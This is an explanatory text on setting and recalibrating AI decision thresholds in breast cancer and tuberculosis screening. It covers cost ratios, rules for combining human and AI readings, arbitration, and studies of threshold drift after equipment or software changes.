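The threshold formula works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every estimate by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4%, and would probably refuse a biopsy. ADNEX had a milder version of this problem. The test group had 23% more cancers than the model predicted, and with errors weighted nine to one, the threshold with the lowest actual cost was 6%, rather than the 10% the formula gives. A site can correct this by recalibrating the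 model on its own cases.

Researchers have applied the same approach to bail, where a false alarm means restricting a defendant who would have caused no trouble. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges' decisions with those of a risk-scoring tool. It reports the range of cost ratios for which the judge alone does better, and the range for which the data are inconclusive, rather than choosing one ratio.

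### The best threshold for a pair

As in the method of Kerrigan and colleagues, the AI's threshold should depend on the human's verdict, and the costs of errors determine where each threshold lies. With independent errors, the odds of cancer after both readings are:

prior odds × human's likelihood ratio × AI's likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how many times as common a result is among women with cancer as among women without. The programme should recall a woman if the final odds are at least C_FP / C_FN, or 1/R. In the running example the prior odds are 1/99, and the human's likelihood ratio is again 16 or 0.21. With R = 40, the AI's result has to meet these requirements:

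| | Minimum likelihood ratio | Minimum chance of cancer, from the AI's score alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI reading alone | 2.5 | 2.4% |
| Human said positive | 0.15 | 0.16% |
| Human said negative | 11.8 | 10.6% |

A threshold of 2.4% would be best if the AI worked alone, but it is wrong after either a positive or a negative human verdict. If the verdict is positive, the AI should dismiss the case only if it is very confident that there is no cancer. If the verdict is negative, the AI should overrule it only on strong evidence.

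*On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) proves a general version of this for two detectors with independent observations. The second detector's best thresholds depend on the first one's verdict. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted sum of verdicts, a rule that Chair and Varshney published in 1986. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) uses this rule to combine several warning signs of sepsis in newborn babies. The calculation relies on independence. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that only with independence can a single table of the human's error rates apply at every AI score.

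Most programmes use a fixed rule and a single AI threshold. Under the either-positive rule, the AI's result matters only when the human says negative, so the AI should use the strict threshold, 10.6%. Under the both-positive rule, the AI's result matters only when the human says positive, so it should use the lenient threshold, 0.16%. A default chosen for an AI working alone would be too loose for the either-positive rule and too strict for the both-positive rule. The National Academies similarly noted that if any failed check can mark an employee as a security risk, the polygraph's cutoff may have to be stricter, which would lower its sensitivity.

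With either of these rules, the second reader gains nothing from seeing the first reader's verdict. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (2014) proves this for any number of independent readers. A reader's verdict makes a difference only if the others have left the decision open, so each reader can assume that they have.

The human's best threshold depends on the AI's in the same way, so ideally a programme would set both together. This is difficult even when both decision-makers are machines. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) notes that two identical sensors sometimes do best with different rules. Mastrianni and colleagues consider it impossible to set both together with radiologists and commercial AI products, so in practice a programme has to adjust the AI to suit how the radiologists already work.

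### Which rule is best in the running example

If the AI reports only a verdict, the choice of rule comes down to which of four groups of women to recall.

| Human | AI | With cancer | Without cancer | Women without cancer for each with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 68 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Positive | Negative | 12 | 455 | 38 |
| Negative | Positive | 17 | 752 | 44 |
| Negative | Negative | 3 | 8,653 | 2,884 |

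A programme should recall a group if R is higher than the number in the last column. Both-positive is therefore best while a miss costs less than about 38 false alarms, following the human is best between about 38 and 44, and either-positive is best above that. (Recalling the last group as well would mean recalling everyone.)

Shared errors change these limits. With the covariances used earlier, the human alone flags only 6 of the cancers, along with 356 healthy women, and the AI alone flags 11, along with 653 healthy women. Both groups contain about 59 healthy women per cancer, so following the human is no longer the best choice at any R. A programme with R = 50 that wrongly assumed independence would choose either-positive when both-positive would be better.

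R is hard to estimate for real programmes, but their decisions give some idea of it. The second readers in the Dutch study raised about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer they found. A programme that keeps its second readers must think finding a cancer is worth at least that many false alarms, even before counting the readers' time. At R = 6.5, both-positive is clearly the best rule in the table, although it finds only 68 cancers, compared with 80 for the human alone. Few screening programmes would accept such a loss, so either they value finding a cancer at much more than 6.5 false alarms or they don't decide by weighing one against the other.

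### The cost of arbitration

A tie-break avoids having to treat all the women in a disputed group alike, but somebody has to review each case. Let a be the cost of one arbitration, measured in false alarms, and suppose that the third reader is as accurate on disputed cases as the first human is on ordinary ones. Compared with both-positive, the tie-break finds 23.2 more cancers and raises 60 more false alarms, and it takes 1,237 arbitrations. It is the better rule if:

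R > 2.6 + 53a

Compared with either-positive, it misses 5.8 more cancers but avoids 1,147 false alarms. It is better if:

R < 198 − 213a

The table combines these limits with a third comparison, against the human alone, which matters only in the last two rows.

| Cost of one arbitration, in false alarms | Tie-break is best if a miss costs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 198 false alarms |
| 0.1 | 8 to 177 |
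| 0.25 | 16 to 145 |
| 0.5 | 29 to 91 |
| 0.7 | 42 to 49 |
| More than 0.72 | Never |

The both-positive rule is best below each range, except in the 0.7 row, where following the human is best between 38 and 42. The either-positive rule is best above each range.

Vickers and colleagues suggest estimating a cost like a by asking how many patients it would be worth testing to find one case if the test were perfect. If a programme would accept 1,000 arbitrations to find one cancer, each arbitration counts as a thousandth of a miss, or 0.04 false alarms at R = 40. The value of a is probably small, because arbitration takes a second look at some images, while a false alarm takes a clinic visit and causes days of worry. The third reader's accuracy is the bigger uncertainty. If arbitration were no better than a coin toss, the tie-break would never be the best rule, even if a were zero.

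### When nobody will state a cost ratio

Programmes rarely publish a value for R and usually set the threshold by some other rule. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* shows that ranking cases by likelihood ratio gives the highest sensitivity for any fixed false-positive rate, the lowest false-positive rate for any fixed sensitivity, and the lowest expected cost for any pair of costs. These three goals differ only in the cutoff they require, so one can work backwards from any cutoff, however it was chosen, to the costs that would justify it.

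One common rule is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives both measures the same weight, but Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that maximising it sets R to (1 − prevalence) / prevalence. A miss then counts as much as one false alarm at 50% prevalence, and as much as 99 at 1% prevalence. An oncologist who used the index to test for lung cancer would have to value a missed cancer differently in men and women, only because the disease is more common in men. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a threshold chosen this way led the AI to flag 18.6% of all mammograms, which is several times the share of women that screening programmes recall.

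Another option is to fix one error rate and minimise the other, for example by requiring at least 90% sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this can lead to very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence, so it has no basis in the costs of errors. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* raised the AI's target sensitivity from 95% to 99.5% for three eye diseases, and the effect varied by disease. For age-related macular degeneration, the sensitivity of one combination of AI and human readers rose from 85.4% to 94.0%, while specificity fell from 99.2% to 96.7%. For retinal vein occlusion, sensitivity rose by less than one point. A health authority that sets such a target is accepting however many false positives it takes to find the last few cases, so it should at least estimate that number first.

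Matching the AI's specificity to that of human readers makes the comparison between them fairer. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the developer recommended a threshold score of 10, but the AI matched the average human reader's specificity at 4.5. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 raised the number of cancerous breasts the AI flagged from 282 to 293 out of 318, compared with 278 for the average human. However, using a matched threshold in a screening service assumes that radiologists already strike the right balance between missed cancers and false positives, when their balance may just reflect habit. Matching also sets the specificity of each reader separately, not that of their combined decision. If a human and an AI both have 95% specificity and their errors are independent, the either-positive rule has a specificity of only 90.3%.

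Sometimes staffing sets the threshold. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* simulated a service in which one radiologist reads a two-dimensional image for each woman with a low AI score, and two read the full three-dimensional images for the others. An AI threshold of about 5 kept the total workload roughly the same as in ordinary double reading. The service would then find 8.26 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.46 if two radiologists read both kinds of image for everyone, so the staffing limit would mean missing about one more cancer per 5,000 women. A Norwegian programme that could review only the top 2% of examinations would miss cancers it could have found by accepting 24 false alarms for each, even if its doctors thought that worthwhile. Whoever sets the budget is in effect choosing the threshold, and may not realise it.

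Non-inferiority margins involve a similar choice. In the running example, Kelly and colleagues' five-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity would treat 5 extra missed cancers and 495 extra false alarms as equally tolerable, the same 99-to-one ratio as the Youden index. Margins can also affect which product a service buys. In *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)*, every AI system whose AUC is within 0.05 of the best one goes on to a test with ten radiologists. If several still qualify after researchers compare detection and reading times, the radiologists' views on ease of use can determine which is chosen. This may be sensible, but convenience can then outweigh a real difference in accuracy.

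Vendors and researchers make most of these choices, because they supply the default thresholds and write the trial protocols. They are the right people to measure each threshold's effects, but they have no special authority on how many healthy women it is acceptable to alarm to find one cancer. In ordinary care, a doctor and patient can settle this between them, but a screening programme applies one threshold to everybody. A public body should therefore choose it, after hearing from clinicians and women who have been through screening. The National Academies warn that estimating the costs of errors often takes an in-depth policy analysis. Economic models can help with part of it. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* favours AI with radiologist arbitration over AI alone, because AI alone might find more cancers but at a higher cost.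 Even without an exact figure for R, a published range like the one for ovarian surgery would rule out many thresholds.

### Designs in which people read only some cases

The two conditional thresholds in the running example also show which cases a person needs to read. At R = 40, if the AI puts a woman's chance of cancer below 0.16%, the programme should send her home even if the human would have said positive. If the AI puts it above 10.6%, the programme should recall her even if the human would have said negative. The human's verdict changes the decision only between these two thresholds, so in theory people could skip all the other cases. This assumes that the AI's probabilities are accurate at both extremes and that the human is equally reliable at every AI score, so researchers have tested such designs on real mammograms.

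In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested decision referral, in which a radiologist reads only the cases between the two thresholds. They set the thresholds on one set of German mammograms and simulated the results on others, including 82,851 from two screening sites whose data had not been used to develop the AI. In the last three rows below, the first percentage is the AI's target sensitivity at the lower threshold, and the second is its target specificity at the upper one.

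| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI correctly dismisses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Referral, 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall but more accurate on the cases where it was confident, so the middle version beat both the radiologist and the AI alone. Moving from the middle version to the one in the last row would find 3.5 more of every 100 cancers, with about 93 more false alarms for each extra cancer found if prevalence were 1%. Leibig and colleagues chose the middle version because it gave the largest gain in sensitivity without lowering the radiologist's specificity, so they too set the threshold by matching the human.

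At a target sensitivity of 97%, the AI dismisses about 3% of the cancers that screening would have found. In a service that finds 90 cancers per 10,000 women, that is roughly three cancers among the 6,300 or so women whose mammograms the AI dismisses. A single radiologist would have missed some of these too. The study considered the AI's use by only one of the two readers, so the other could still have caught them. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use the system, but since the AI would dismiss the same mammograms for both, more than 60% of women would have no human reader. The risk to these women is also unclear because the data left out interval cancers. Vara, the company that developed the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors. The PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based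 mammography screening*, later put a version of this design into routine use, with radiologists still making the final decisions.

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns which cases to refer to clinicians. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) trained it on cases for which they had the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true outcome. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right, and defers to the clinicians when they are. A setting chosen beforehand determines how much weight sensitivity gets relative to specificity, so CoDoC also requires a value judgement.

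A simpler method would be to try every pair of thresholds and keep the best. With few cancers in the training data, many pairs do equally well, and some of them will fail on new cases. CoDoC avoids this by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small one.

Among 25,856 English women, double reading with arbitration had 67.6% sensitivity and 96.1% specificity. One version of CoDoC reached 68.3% sensitivity and 96.9% specificity, while human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Another reached 71.0% and 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the second version as more sensitive, with non-inferior specificity under a five-point margin. In this group, the one-point loss of specificity amounts to about 250 extra false alarms for 14 more cancers detected, or 18 per additional cancer. Many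 programmes might accept that, but the margin would have allowed about 1,270 extra false alarms, or 90 per additional cancer.

They also tested CoDoC on tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, where a positive chest X-ray leads to a sputum test. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of five commercial AI systems, but didn't help the two most accurate ones. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test cases and use up to ten score ranges for deferral, but it still gained almost nothing. For those two systems, the AI's score contained too little information about when a radiologist would do better.

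One reason may be that an AI's score is a poor measure of the AI's reliability. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how a Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom therefore used a separate measure of uncertainty. The AI gives each mammogram a probability of cancer and an estimate of how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the case as usual. The researchers used half of 41,469 past examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to test them.

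The AI's predictions were classed as certain for 38% of the examinations. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 for double reading, and the detection rate would have been 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the certain cases and 0.87 on the others, so the measure of uncertainty picked out the harder cases. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be sent to radiologists.

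In the test half, the AI would have dismissed one cancer that screening had found. The woman was 52 and had ductal carcinoma in situ. The first radiologist had cleared her, but the second had flagged her, and arbitration led to her recall. Because this was a single case among nearly 8,000 examinations that the AI decided alone, the true rate could easily be several times higher. The second radiologist also corrected the first one's mistake, and a service loses that safeguard when no radiologist reads the mammogram.

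The AI would also have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could check the AI's recalls as well as the uncertain cases. This would add only four or five readings per 1,000 examinations. It would prevent some false alarms but would not help women whom the AI had wrongly cleared.

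## Setting a threshold at a site and keeping it right

A screening programme can decide how likely cancer must be before it recalls a woman by weighing the consequences of each kind of error. It must then find the AI score that matches that likelihood on its own machines and among the people it screens, and the right score can change when the equipment or software changes. Kelly and colleagues used Google's mammography AI to study both problems. They set thresholds for five NHS services using old mammograms, then ran the system on new ones at two of those services.

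### A separate threshold for each service

The first part of the study covered 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. The researchers used the same model at every service but gave each service its own threshold, because the services differed in their machines, their populations and how readily they recalled women. For each service, they chose the threshold with the highest sensitivity that the service could tolerate clinically and operationally. They did this on a tuning set of mammograms from a different period and from women who were not in the test.

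With 39 months of follow-up, the first human readers caught 43.7% of the cancers, about ten percentage points fewer than the AI. The AI would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with the first readers' 5.5%. Among women at their first screen, who have no earlier mammograms for a reader to compare, the AI would have recalled 7.1% while the first readers recalled 11.8%, and the AI found slightly more cancers. Among women who had been screened before, the AI would have recalled more than the first readers did. Because the same threshold led to fewer recalls than the first readers made in one group and more in the other, a service might do better with a separate threshold for each group.

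The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but it marked the exact spot in only 58% of those it flagged. An arbiter who sees a mark on healthy tissue has little reason to uphold the flag, so a service would probably find fewer than a quarter of interval cancers this way.

The researchers then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943. The fall was less than half because two people still read the cases that the AI couldn't process. Arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. If an arbitration reading took five times as long as an ordinary one, total reading time would fall by 32.1%. The saving would disappear only if it took about 25 times as long, so in these services the AI would not simply have moved the work to arbitration.

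The human and AI pair flagged 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that two humans had flagged. These counts somewhat overstate the pair's performance, because the researchers could model only which cancers would reach arbitration or the clinic, and real arbiters would have dismissed some of them.

### The same system in 2023

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the AI read the mammograms of 9,266 women at two London services without affecting their care. The researchers set the starting thresholds on data from about 2016. After roughly two weeks they reviewed the results. It was too early to know which women had cancer, so they judged the thresholds by recall rate, with two requirements:

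- The AI should recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader.
- The predicted arbitration rate should stay below 2.5 times the rate with human readers only.

Both services were far outside the first limit. The researchers used the new data to raise each threshold, then began a second period of monitoring.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
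| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, raised threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

At service 1, the AI ended exactly at the limit, but only because the first readers recalled more women in the second period, an increase small enough to be due to chance. If their recall rate had stayed at 3.8%, the AI would have been 2.9 points above them. At service 2, the AI ended 5.3 points above the first readers, so the correction was clearly insufficient.

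The arbitration limit of 2.5 times the usual rate probably gave no protection at service 2. In the older data, that service sent every proposed recall to arbitration, which came to 12.1% of cases, so its limit would be about 30%. Even at the original threshold, the AI and the first reader together could have flagged at most 17.6% of women, well below that limit. A limit set as a multiple of the current rate allows the largest increase at services that already arbitrate the most.

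The AI could still tell suspicious breasts from normal ones as well as before, with an AUC for individual breasts of 0.98 in both the old and the new data when scored against the same short follow-up. But its scores had moved relative to the threshold, and Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes. One is newer mammography machines. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Human readers had also become less inclined to recall, especially at service 2, which widened the gap without any change in the AI. The mix of women also varied from week to week. The study could not separate these effects, so it is hard to say whether a third threshold at service 2 would have held.

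### Why the recall rate can't show missed cancers

A reader's recall rate depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

Recall rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Screening found cancer in about 0.8% of the London women. At that prevalence, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% would lower the recall rate by only 0.24 percentage points. A busy service's weekly rate varies by more than that by chance, so the AI could start missing a third of the cancers it used to catch without anyone noticing. Raising the threshold to reduce recalls can also make the AI miss more cancers but never fewer, and the recall rate doesn't show how many more.

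Measuring an AI's sensitivity by counting cancers takes a long time. The two London services found 73 cancers during the whole study, and service 1 found only 23. If an AI flagged 20 of those 23, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 97%. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At service 2's pace, that would take three to six months. The count would still leave out cancers that neither the human readers nor the AI noticed.

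Even a low recall rate can be a sign of trouble. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested one commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. It first applied a common threshold of 23 out of 100, then found the best threshold for each machine.

| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Screen-detected cancers flagged | Own threshold | Flagged | Screen-detected cancers flagged |
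|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |

On the Philips machine, the AI was missing more than a third of the cancers that radiologists had found, even though the share of women it flagged looked good there and worrying on the Siemens and GE machines. Those cancers had a median score of 28, compared with about 75 on the other two machines. The AI's developer said it had trained the system mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may be why.

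Lowering the Philips threshold recovered only four of the 12 missed cancers. The true results may be slightly worse, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. The researchers suggest that a programme might have to stop using the AI on some machines.

### When the equipment changes

A software upgrade can change a mammography machine's images enough that the AI reading them needs a new threshold. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI on past examinations from a UK screening service. At the threshold chosen beforehand, the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. Local calibration brought the AI's rate down to 13.0%. The AI's recall rate had also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment,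 so the researchers needed a separate threshold for each version of that software. With those thresholds, the AI flagged 277 of 303 screen-detected cancers and 47 of 138 interval cancers.

The upgrade changed how the machine processed its images but left the AI software as it was, so a service might install one without thinking of it as a change to its AI. Differences in image processing are common between machines. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, processing settings and radiation doses. The audit did not run an AI on the images, so it can't show how many of these differences would matter.

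The cases in the tuning set also affect the result. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* calibrated three AI systems using only invasive cancers or only in situ ones, then applied the thresholds to a realistic mix. False-positive rates ranged from 8.9% below the expected rate to 41.8% above it. A service that calibrates on whatever cancers are available could therefore get a poor threshold even if its machines never change.

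### How tuberculosis programmes calibrate

Tuberculosis programmes can check a threshold much faster than breast screening programmes can. People whose chest X-rays score above the threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test such as Xpert, which detects the bacterium's DNA. Results usually come back within days.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software since 2021. In June 2025 it approved six products for screening people aged 15 and over, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO (2025) still allows the software to replace human readers, although the recommendation is conditional. Its guidelines don't set a universal threshold. The same product at the same threshold performed very differently from place to place, so WHO considers it essential to calibrate each product for each setting and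 population. After calibration, WHO advises programmes to keep comparing the software's results with human readings and laboratory tests, and to track the share of X-rays it calls abnormal.

WHO's toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* explains how to set a threshold with a full calibration study. The programme first collects X-rays from local people and laboratory results that show who has tuberculosis. It then runs the software on the X-rays, calculates the sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold, and picks the one that best fits its aims and budget. Where tuberculosis is rare, the programme must test a great many healthy people to find enough cases.

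A guide from the Stop TB Partnership, an international body that supports tuberculosis programmes, describes three cheaper methods. In iterative calibration, a programme starts with a rough threshold and a target, such as a certain sensitivity. It tests a sample of people, adjusts the threshold, tests another sample and pools the results, and repeats this until it reaches the target. In reactive adjustment, the programme changes the threshold only when something looks wrong, for example when many people with low scores turn out to have tuberculosis. In "set and forget", which the guide doesn't generally recommend, the programme keeps the starting threshold throughout.

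*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of iterative calibration in Tondo, a poor and crowded district of Manila. A mobile team had been X-raying residents, and its radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people for a sputum test. The researchers ran the software, CAD4TB version 7, on those X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have referred as many people as the radiologists had. The researchers set the starting threshold slightly lower, at 25, to catch more cases.

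The laboratory could take about 30 samples a day from the software's referrals, and the team screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most 35% of them. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5% of 88 people, and the team raised the threshold from 25 to 28. The excess was only two or three referrals and could easily have been chance, but the team had expected a threshold of 25 to run close to the limit, and raising it early was a precaution with little downside.

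The next change was based on much better evidence. After nearly eight months, the team looked at the test results by score. Among people who scored 28 to 31, only 7 of 473 had tested positive. Raising the threshold to 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed those seven cases, out of 340 found. The team accepted this, so it was willing to miss one case to avoid about 57 tests. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have avoided 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, or 26%.

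The true losses are probably larger. People below the threshold generally had a sputum test only if they reported symptoms, so the 340 cases leave out most of those with low scores. The programme therefore knew much more about the cases it would miss by raising the threshold than about the extra cases it might find by lowering it.

A threshold doesn't transfer well between places, even for the same version of the same product. In a Bangladeshi study that the Stop TB Partnership uses as an example, CAD4TB version 7 had 85% sensitivity at a threshold equivalent to 70. At a mobile screening site in Tondo, Manila, even a lower threshold of 60 would have caught at most 74% of cases. Many of the people screened there may have had milder disease, which is harder to see on an X-ray. Scores from different products are even less comparable. In the same Bangladeshi study, another product needed a threshold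 of 45 to reach 85% sensitivity.

### When the AI itself is updated

A new software version can shift the scores as much as new equipment can. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of another product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for tuberculosis.

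| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

The new version was slightly better overall, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.76. But a programme that installed it and kept the old threshold would have sent 36% more people for testing and found 17 more cases, about one for every 34 extra tests. Some programmes might welcome that, and it looks worthwhile by the Manila team's standard, but a laboratory already at its limit could not do the extra tests. The programme would also have changed its balance of errors without deciding to.

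At the new threshold, the two versions performed about equally well. The improvement in AUC came mostly from thresholds with lower sensitivity than a screening programme would accept, so in ordinary use the update required recalibration but brought little benefit. Other sites shouldn't copy the exact thresholds, because nearly everyone in the test had an X-ray that a radiologist had already found suspicious, and a normal screening population would include many more people with clear lungs.

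Codlin and colleagues complain that developers give programmes little guidance on what has changed between versions. A programme can partly protect itself by keeping a library of past X-rays with known results, as these researchers did, and running each new version on it before switching.

### Moving the threshold, recalibrating the scores or retraining

Moving the threshold is the easiest correction, and it is enough when the AI still ranks cases correctly but its scores have drifted up or down. This seems to have happened in London and Ho Chi Minh City. A site with several kinds of machine may need a threshold for each. In the Swiss data, separate thresholds raised the AI's overall sensitivity from 83.8% to 85.4% and its specificity from 81.8% to 87.7%, because a common threshold had been too loose on two machines and too strict on the third.

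Recalibrating the scores means converting them so that a given score means the same chance of disease everywhere. If a programme only needs a yes-or-no verdict, this has the same effect as moving the threshold. Recalibration matters more when people see the scores, or when a rule combines the AI's probability with a human verdict. A radiologist who has learned on a Siemens machine that cancers usually score about 75 could be misled by a score of 28 on a Philips one. Kelly and colleagues found that their AI's scores were not accurate probabilities, and suggest that adding a calibration step might make it easier to set thresholds across sites. But recalibration needs enough confirmed cases across the whole range of scores, while a recall rate is available within days.

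Neither correction changes the AI's ranking of cases from the same machine. If cancers and healthy tissue get similar scores, as they often did on the Philips machine, the developer has to retrain the model on suitable images, or the site has to stop using it on that machine. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate drift, but retraining to be necessary after substantial changes in how machines take images. A retrained model is a new version, so every site that uses it has to calibrate again.

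A site should therefore check the AI's ranking before changing the threshold. The best check is the AUC on recent local cases, calculated separately for each machine. If there are too few confirmed cancers for that, the site can compare their scores with those of earlier cancers, which would at least reveal a fall as large as the Swiss one.

Regulators treat these changes differently. Some products let the user set the threshold. RCRT (2026), the Thai college of radiologists, describes CAD4TB version 7 as having a user-defined threshold, so a programme that changes it is using the product as intended. If the approved product has a fixed threshold, the manufacturer is normally responsible for any change to it. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which can easily include retraining.

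A predetermined change control plan is meant to spare the manufacturer a new application for each change. The manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve, and the regulator reviews the plan along with the product. Kelly and colleagues see such plans as part of the continuous monitoring that screening AI will need. The plans suit threshold changes well, since the manufacturer can specify the permitted range and the evidence required. They can't cover a hospital's upgrade to its own X-ray machine, so the hospital still has to notice if the upgrade changes the AI's results.

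## Resolving disagreements between the human and the AI

An AI's flag leads to a diagnosis only if somebody acts on it. If the human reader did not flag the same case, arbiters usually decide whether to act. Most of the simulations described earlier reused old arbitration decisions, so they could not show how arbiters treat a verdict from an AI.

### Designing an arbitration procedure

A programme first has to decide whether arbiters review only disagreements or every proposed recall. Reviewing agreed recalls takes more work but lets arbiters dismiss false alarms that both readers raised. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre searched for published studies of this practice when preparing its screening guidelines and found none.

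Screening services must also choose who settles disagreements. In Australia, a highly experienced third reader does this, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*. England used to reserve the role for doctors, but PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) opened it to suitably skilled radiographers, partly to reduce delays from staff shortages. Kelly and colleagues point out that some services still let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. At those services, an AI second reader would do some of the radiographers' work but create more work for radiologists, who are harder to find.

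Arbiters also need information about the verdicts they are reviewing. Telling them which verdict came from the AI is useful if the AI has known weaknesses, such as being unable to compare a mammogram with earlier ones, but it also lets them discount the AI for no good reason. The AI's marks show where to look, though a mark on healthy tissue may lead arbiters to dismiss a correct one beside it. Its score shows whether a case is borderline or extreme. Earlier mammograms show whether an abnormality is growing, and an abnormality that hasn't changed in three years is less likely to be cancer.

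Services disagree about whether to keep a record of what the AI marked. Manisha Bahl explains in *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026) that radiologists at her hospital don't save the output of their ultrasound AI, because they would then have to justify every disagreement in their reports. Amy Patel's hospital saves it for audits. Wendie Berg adds that the software changes so fast that nobody can later prove what an old version marked. The case for saving the output seems strong for arbitration, because without a record, a service can't find out which of the AI's flags it was wrong to dismiss.

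The Royal College of Radiologists suggests auditing the share of detected cancers that only one reader flagged. This should be about 10%, and a figure below 5% or above 15% may indicate a problem, possibly that arbiters are sending home too many women with cancer. The College wrote this guidance for two human readers. If an AI's errors overlap less with a person's than two people's errors do, a healthy share would be higher.

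### 50,000 women at two London centres

Warren and colleagues had real arbiters decide the disputed cases. They ran Google's AI on past mammograms from 25,000 women at each of two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI couldn't process 8.7% of the cases, and a few others lacked reliable data, which left 45,602 women.

The study had two arms, and every woman was in both. In the human arm, the two verdicts came from the people who had originally read her mammogram. In the AI arm, the AI's verdict replaced the second reader's. There were 8,732 arbitrations across the two arms. The researchers repeated arbitration in the human arm instead of using the original decisions, so that arbitration took place under the same conditions in both arms.

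Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers arbitrated in pairs, with each pair reaching a joint decision. Only one of the 22 had used AI for this work before. Beforehand, they watched a ten-minute video about the system and worked through 100 training cases that showed the AI's decision and the true outcome. For each case, a pair looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening round, then at the first reader's notes and either the human second reader's notes or the AI's marks. They knew when the second reader was an AI but didn't see its scores.

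| | Centre 1 (disagreements only) | Centre 2 (every proposed recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations, human arm | 891 (3.9%) | 2,558 (11.3%) |
| Arbitrations, AI arm | 2,158 (9.4%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |
| Women recalled, human arm | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Women recalled, AI arm | 3.7% | 4.2% |
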